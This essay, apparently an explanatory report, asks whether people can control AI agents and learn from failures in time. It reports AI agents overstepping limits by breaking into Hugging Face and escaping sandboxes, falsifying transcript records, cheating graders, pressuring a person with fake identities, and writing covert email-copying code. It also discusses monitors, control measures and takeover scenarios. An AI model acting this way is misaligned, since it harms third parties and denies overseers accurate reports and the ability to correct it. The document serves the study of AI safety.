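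Defenders make more lasting gains when they remove a whole class of flaw, because attackers then have to look for other flaws. Many attacks on phones exploited errors in how programs use memory. Google's programmers began writing new Android code in languages that rule out most of these errors, and the share of Android's security flaws caused by such errors fell from 76% in 2019 to 24% in 2024.

### Conditions for controlling adaptive things

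The four cases differ in ways that help to explain their results:

| | Adapts more slowly than its controllers | Coordinates poorly | Shares interests with them | They can replace it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm animals | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Reliable control of some species |
| Organisations | Roughly equal | Partly | Partly | Usually, but slowly | Workable, with steady losses |
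| Bacteria | No | No | Mostly not | No | More resistance, fewer deaths per head |
| Computer intruders | Roughly equal | No | No | No | Faster detection, larger losses |

Silver foxes breed once a year, and the breeder decides which of them do. Some bacteria can divide every 20 minutes in good conditions, while a new antibiotic usually takes at least ten years to develop. AI agents fall between these extremes. When a model's weights stay fixed during use, its developer can often retrain it within days, but within a single task an agent can try many routes around an obstacle before a human reviewer has read about the first. The developer's advantage would shrink if companies let models keep learning during use.

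Coordination is already a problem, since hundreds of agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Criminals who work together risk one of them talking, and a single clerk who objects can bring down a fraud inside a company. Copies of one model have had the same training, so they may be less likely to disagree. Operators can cut the connections between them, which nobody can do to bacteria exchanging genes.

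People give farm animals food and protection, and employees get wages, but it is unclear what an AI agent gets. It has no salary to lose, so the deterrence formula has no obvious *F*. Developers rely on training to give it suitable aims, but they cannot yet read its internal workings well enough to confirm that the training worked.

The strongest advantage people have now is that they can replace an agent. An operator can stop it, go back to an earlier version or buy another company's model. A firm could lose that ability for ordinary commercial reasons, once it has dismissed the staff who used to do the work and built its systems around one agent. It would lose it more abruptly if the agent copied itself to computers the firm could not reach. Purdue's lobbying suggests that companies selling agents might also resist rules that would make them withdraw a profitable one.

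Four cases are too few to show which condition matters most, especially as farm animals largely meet all the conditions and bacteria meet almost none. Still, people have had fairly dependable control over animals and organisations, which they can replace, but face an endless contest with bacteria and intruders, which they cannot. So *r* looks fairly high for an agent that a company could switch off tomorrow with little loss. It looks low for agents that a company can no longer do without, or that have spread beyond its own computers, because these are more like bacteria and intruders.

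## Whether control can still be learned from failures in time

People who defend computer networks learn from break-ins, much as engineers learned from burst boilers. But an accident teaches people how to prevent the next one only under four conditions:

- Somebody notices it.
- Investigators can find its cause.
- Enough people survive, with enough power to act, to correct it.
- The correction arrives before the technology has changed too much for it to work.

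Steamboat boilers met all four conditions, though slowly. Explosions were obvious, and a boiler built in 1850 still burst for the reasons that the Franklin Institute had studied in the 1830s. For AI, people disagree most about whether failures would be survivable.

### Whether people would get a second attempt

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humanity "only gets one shot" at superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, because a superintelligence with the wrong goals would leave nobody able to correct it. By contrast, they write, if a nuclear power plant explodes, people elsewhere can learn from it and do better next time.

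This argument is compatible with practising on weaker systems, but it assumes that methods that work on them may fail on the first system strong enough to defeat its makers, and that the makers won't find out until then.

In *An Outside View of AI Control*, Hanson says he thinks failures would stay local. He accepts that a small loss of control could become total if a single AI suddenly improved itself far beyond all others. But he expects most progress to come from many small contributions, as it does now, so that no system gets that far ahead. A faulty system would then mainly harm the people who chose to rely on it, such as someone who let an AI pick their dates and had some bad ones.

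Even on this view, the future could be dangerous. Hanson has estimated that an economy run by AI might double every month, and he says that wars and revolutions could speed up along with it. If the economy now doubles every 20 years, monthly doubling would be 240 times as fast, and the kind of war that now happens once every 20 years could happen every month. He advises people who cannot speed up to find allies who can.

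Survival also depends on preparation. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly from cases in which it would be impossible. He argues that preparation can make regaining control possible in some of the latter cases, for instance by installing physical switches that let humans cut the power quickly. An AI that works against its controllers might still leave dormant copies that restart after the emergency. Large-scale power or network shutdowns would also do enormous damage, so officials might hesitate for too long.

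### Olah's scale and the steam engine

The number of attempts people need depends on how hard the problem is. Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, drew a graph of views on how hard it will be to align superintelligent AI, or get it to pursue the aims people intend. His scale starts at trivial and rises through the steam engine and the Apollo Moon programme to P versus NP, an unsolved problem in mathematics.

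Evan Hubinger uses this scale in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) to explain why he is worried. He leads an alignment team at Anthropic and thinks most current models are fairly well aligned. He expects developers to succeed if they only have to train away faults that are easy to detect, which he rates as no harder than the steam engine. But he thinks alignment could well be as hard as Apollo, because developers haven't yet met the hard parts.

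A person can now usually read the record of what a model did and judge whether it was acceptable. This gives developers reliable judgments to use in training, which they would lose if a system's work were too complex for them to follow. The misaligned models that developers have found so far were also bad at hiding their misalignment, and often wrote out their bad reasoning in full.

Hubinger worries most about training models on long real-world tasks, such as running a business for profit, which could reward them for gathering money and influence. At the start of 2024, he gave this a 20–25% chance of causing a catastrophic problem. Nearly two years later, he wrote that developers had done little such training, so the absence of trouble was weak evidence. He had clearly lowered his estimate for only one risk, that pretraining alone would produce a misaligned model, from 5–10% to 1–5%. Jan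 Leike, another alignment researcher at Anthropic, agrees that the work is still on "easy mode", according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*.

A reply on the same forum, *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, argues that everyone could die even at this level of difficulty. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, and in 1769 Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle. Cugnot left out brakes, which no earlier steam machine had needed, and he is said to have driven it into a wall. In the reply's thought experiment, someone builds that vehicle in 1765 knowing that any serious mistake would kill them. Developers of superintelligence could be in the same position if their methods worked on one model and failed on the next, with no chance to fix the fault even if it needed only a little tinkering.

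Some readers objected that Olah's scale probably measures the total effort needed. Others thought his steam-engine world was one where developers can test as they go, so a problem without retries belongs higher on the scale. If so, the disagreement is partly about definitions, since everyone agrees that a problem is harder without retries. Another reader pointed out that even if any new model could have a new fault, a fatal one isn't necessarily likely.

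Whether people can still learn to control AI agents from failures in time depends on the risk per generation of models and the number of generations. If each new generation has a 2% chance of a fault that nobody can correct, the chance of at least one such fault in ten generations is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. At 10% per generation, it is about 65%. Nobody has measured this risk, but even a small risk per generation can add up.

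Hubinger proposes creating failures that people can survive. Researchers deliberately give a model a hidden fault, then test whether their methods can find and remove it. The Wrights similarly got their early practice with gliders tethered close to the ground. However, a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arises in training.

### The breach of Hugging Face

Events in 2026 tested the four conditions. In May and June, OpenAI was training research models that it did not intend to release, and it meant to keep many of the agents isolated from one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 12 May one agent left a note in an internal software store asking other agents for a missing file. Other agents later used the store as a message board and found ways to reach the internet.

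In July, OpenAI ran a difficult cybersecurity evaluation. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI studying what followed. They found that about 1,200 agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files within a week, and that roughly 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

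Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They quickly found a way to work out the answers, but believed OpenAI's automatic scorer would check how they had got them. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. The scorer didn't check the method, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

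Some agents read the message board and left after reasoning that the activity was unethical. Others argued about tactics, and one rejected a proposal to email the owner of a dataset. But more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main attack quickly joined in.

### Incidents at Anthropic

Google, Meta and Anthropic also acknowledged that their models had got into real computer systems without permission. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* (2026) reports that these three companies blamed test environments mistakenly left connected to the internet, whereas OpenAI's agents had worked around their restrictions. Correcting a setting is easier than correcting a model's tendency to work around restrictions, but a model that attacks real systems as soon as it can reach them is also faulty.

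Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) describes two more incidents, which Anthropic disclosed in October. In one, the company's Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned in July to invent and perform example tasks on random web pages, and it sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The tip went to spam and did no harm.

The other incident was more serious. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Anthropic's Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real person into approving malicious software. When Anthropic reviewed the incident, it found it "very difficult" to turn the model away from the attack, even after telling it that it was on the wrong path and that the people were real. Controlling a system includes being able to correct it, and here instructions largely failed to do that. Anthropic says its newer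 models are less likely to take such destructive actions.

### Noticing the failure

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. It knew that AI agents were responsible but could not tell which model they were using, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, and the company connected its agents to the breach the next day.

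In late May, an OpenAI team had seen agents using the message board and reaching the internet. The people who handled an outage of the software store in early July did not understand what the team had seen. They rebuilt the store and let evaluations resume. OpenAI also had monitors that read agents' reasoning, but was not running them on these evaluations. It later found that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

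This resembles Chernobyl, where people in the industry knew of the fault in the control rods but did not act on it. The finding is also hopeful in one respect, because a monitor that already existed could have caught the agents. But the monitor worked in hindsight, after OpenAI had improved it using what it learned from the incident, and the agents wrote down much of what they were doing.

Other failures took longer to notice. Researchers at Transluce, which evaluates AI, found that agents had made crude attempts to break into a Canadian government website on 28 May and 9 June. They reported this to the government on 28 September, four months after the first attempt, and could not say with confidence whose agents they were.

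Agents may also damage the record. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues studied, an agent had made it look as if it had run one command when it had run another. These were small attempts to fool the scorer. But a human investigator would read the same transcripts, and the researchers could not rule out larger changes that they had missed.

### Finding the cause

Investigators of AI failures have an advantage over boiler inspectors, who could not repeat a steamboat explosion with one part changed. The evidence of an AI failure usually survives, and investigators can run the model again. When OpenAI repeated the evaluation with the instructions and software used in its public product, the agents' tendency to break into other systems fell by a factor of more than 100.

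OpenAI also found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation (22%), and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. This is good evidence that impossible tasks contributed to the incident.

It is less clear why the model responded to them this way. During one training run, agents increasingly searched their surroundings for hidden files and scoring code, and training rewarded some of this. OpenAI thinks this "may have contributed". It also believes that training agents to work in teams led some of them to seek out other agents without permission. To test such explanations properly, researchers would have to retrain the model without parts of the training data and compare the results. METR lists this among the methods useful for a thorough investigation, along with access to the models and interviews with staff, according to The Decoder's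 *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

A later incident shows that a safety measure may itself cause trouble. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written programs to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that the company suspected, without being sure, that the behaviour came from training models to resist prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in text that a model will read. Developers had seen a similar effect before, when training on insecure code changed models' behaviour on unrelated subjects.

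### Surviving the failure

People easily survived all of these incidents, which fits Hanson's expectation of local harm. His account of who gets hurt fits less well, because Hugging Face had not chosen to rely on OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, draws a much darker conclusion in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). The cheating she knew of six months earlier involved agents acting alone to edit tests or look up answers, and she judges the attack to be more than halfway from there to an AI takeover. She expects that within another six months agents will be able to secretly keep copies of themselves running inside an AI company. They could then weaken the company's monitoring and recruit newer models as the company handed over more work to them.

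"More than halfway" is her personal impression, and there is no scale to check it against. The agents in July were pursuing test scores and made little effort to hide from people. Each later step in her account also requires people to miss something or hand over more authority. Her point about learning is stronger. If future agents hide their actions better, or companies play incidents down, people may not get another warning as clear as this one.

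### What companies changed

After the breach, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release and held back its largest planned training run. It now requires monitoring the reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in training or evaluation. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. The company is also training models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible, which addresses one of the likely causes of the breach.

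These changes did not prevent another escape. In September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and the company again paused training of its most capable models. It then had teams of its own agents try to break out of its test environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, escaped, and reached the live internet, according to the company's account quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI says it repaired the faults and resumed training on 1 October.

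This is close to what Leveson wanted software engineers to do, which was to experiment before accidents happen. OpenAI adds that its agents found no easy way to reach the internet while staying hidden from its monitors. Outsiders cannot yet confirm how good the protection is. METR and Redwood reported in October that an earlier review had found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

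OpenAI also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was better at completing tasks but had shown unauthorised behaviour. Because shelving a model means giving up revenue, the decision is better evidence of caution than a promise would be. The decision also suggests that about ten weeks of repairs had not removed the underlying tendency. Better containment does not remove it either. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

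Some researchers propose that developers write a safety case for each new model, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Like the steamboat inspections, safety cases would require proof of safety before a model is released. But nobody can yet predict an agent's behavior from tests as reliably as those inspectors could judge a boiler.

### Comparing the speeds

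A correction comes too late if the technology has outgrown it. One measure of AI's pace is the length of task an agent can complete, in the time a skilled person would need. If this doubles every *d* months and control lags by *L* months, task length grows during the lag by

growth = 2^(L/d)

If the length of tasks that agents can do doubles every four months, it doubles six times during a two-year lag, growing by a factor of 64. An agent that could do a day's work when people noticed a fault could do about 13 weeks' work by the time they had corrected it.

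The answer depends heavily on the doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, estimated it at 89 days for the period since 2024 and about 196 days for that since 2019. Later estimates from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute were close to four months.

| Doubling time | Growth during a six-month lag | Growth during a two-year lag |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 4 times | 295 times |
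| 4 months | 2.8 times | 64 times |
| 196 days | 1.9 times | 13 times |

METR counts a model as able to do tasks of a given length if it succeeds half the time, which is far below the reliability that control requires. It also warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure models that can do tasks longer than about 16 hours, and the strongest models have reached that limit. As a result, nobody can tell from these figures whether progress has recently sped up or slowed down. In March METR also corrected an error, which lowered recent results by up to 20%, but this is a smaller problem because the cut amounts to less than six weeks of progress at a four-month doubling time.

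An agent that works 64 times as long has more opportunities to go wrong, but it is not 64 times as hard to control, because an operator can still switch it off. Some corrections also keep working as models improve. Disconnecting a cable blocks that network route however capable the agent is, but a monitor that relies on written reasoning may fail on a model that writes down less of its reasoning.

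Companies have been much quicker than steamboat inspectors were. OpenAI connected its agents to the breach 69 days after the first message on 12 May. If task length doubles every four months, it would have grown by about half in those 69 days, and to 2.2 times its 12 May level by 1 October, when the company resumed training with stronger containment. People can clearly patch systems at this speed, but they have not shown that they can change how agents behave in the same time.

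### Whether AI can speed up control research

Developers hope to narrow the gap by using AI to do the research. The most direct test so far is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from Anthropic and its collaborators. In it, agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten known faults in small language models, including deception, giving in to a user's false beliefs, and obeying instructions hidden in text.

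Five agents worked on each fault in parallel. After reading a survey of earlier research, each agent proposed a training method and wrote a description of it before seeing any result. It then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the result. The agents shared what they had learned and tried again, repeating this cycle for up to 48 hours. Another AI checked their code for forbidden shortcuts, such as using the test questions or copying answers from a stronger model.

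Each fault had three to five tests. For each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that gave good answers 60% of the time before training and 80% afterwards had achieved half the possible improvement. Chen and colleagues combined the tests by taking the geometric mean of these shares. A method that achieved 80% of the possible improvement on two tests and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of zero. Agents therefore could not score well by improving one test and ignoring the others.

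For all ten faults, the best method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. When an agent worked towards only one test, its methods did not carry over.

The team also collected ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety research, who had up to eight hours each and covered seven of the faults. The agents' best methods beat the best human idea for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person. The comparison favours the agents because they could test and revise their ideas, while the people had to submit theirs untested. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of its lead is luck.

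In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on aligning an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Developers would need this arrangement if each model is to help align its successor. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full training. The audit covered only the ten known faults, and the early version had already received some safety training.

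The team found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). Most of these agents ran the same method again, hoping to get a better score by chance, but eight tried to mislead the AI that reviewed their plans. None of the methods the team reported came from cheating. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, so a more determined agent might be harder to catch.

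Somebody also has to check the research. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that AI could produce a convincing but wrong safety assessment without intending to deceive. People can easily check whether a program runs, but judging what a set of experiments implies about a future model is much harder. Training on human approval also removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice.

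Bowkis and colleagues are particularly concerned that different pieces of evidence may share a hidden weakness. Suppose ten studies each have a 30% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.3^10, or about six in a million. But if all ten rely on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and would all wrongly clear the model if it were, the chance is at least 5%. Agents built from the same model are likely to share such assumptions. Human researchers share assumptions too, and experiments and real events usually correct them in time, but with a powerful enough model, the first event to reveal the error could be the disaster.

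Chen and colleagues accept much of this. They limited their study to faults that tests can already measure, and they warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get. Some faults may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and researchers cannot try hundreds of remedies for those in a weekend.

Yudkowsky and Soares go further and doubt that such help will matter much, arguing that an AI would already have to be very capable and very well aligned to solve the problem for superintelligence. The results show that weaker AI can help with weaker models, while people can still safely learn from mistakes, but they do not refute this argument. Hubinger supports using AI this way but wants people to keep working on the hard parts themselves, partly because a race between companies might leave the AI researchers too little time at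 the end.

Chen and colleagues' method shortens the time between describing a fault and finding a remedy. In the Hugging Face case, much of the delay came earlier. An OpenAI team saw agents using the message board in late May, but the company did not understand what the agents had done until 20 July.
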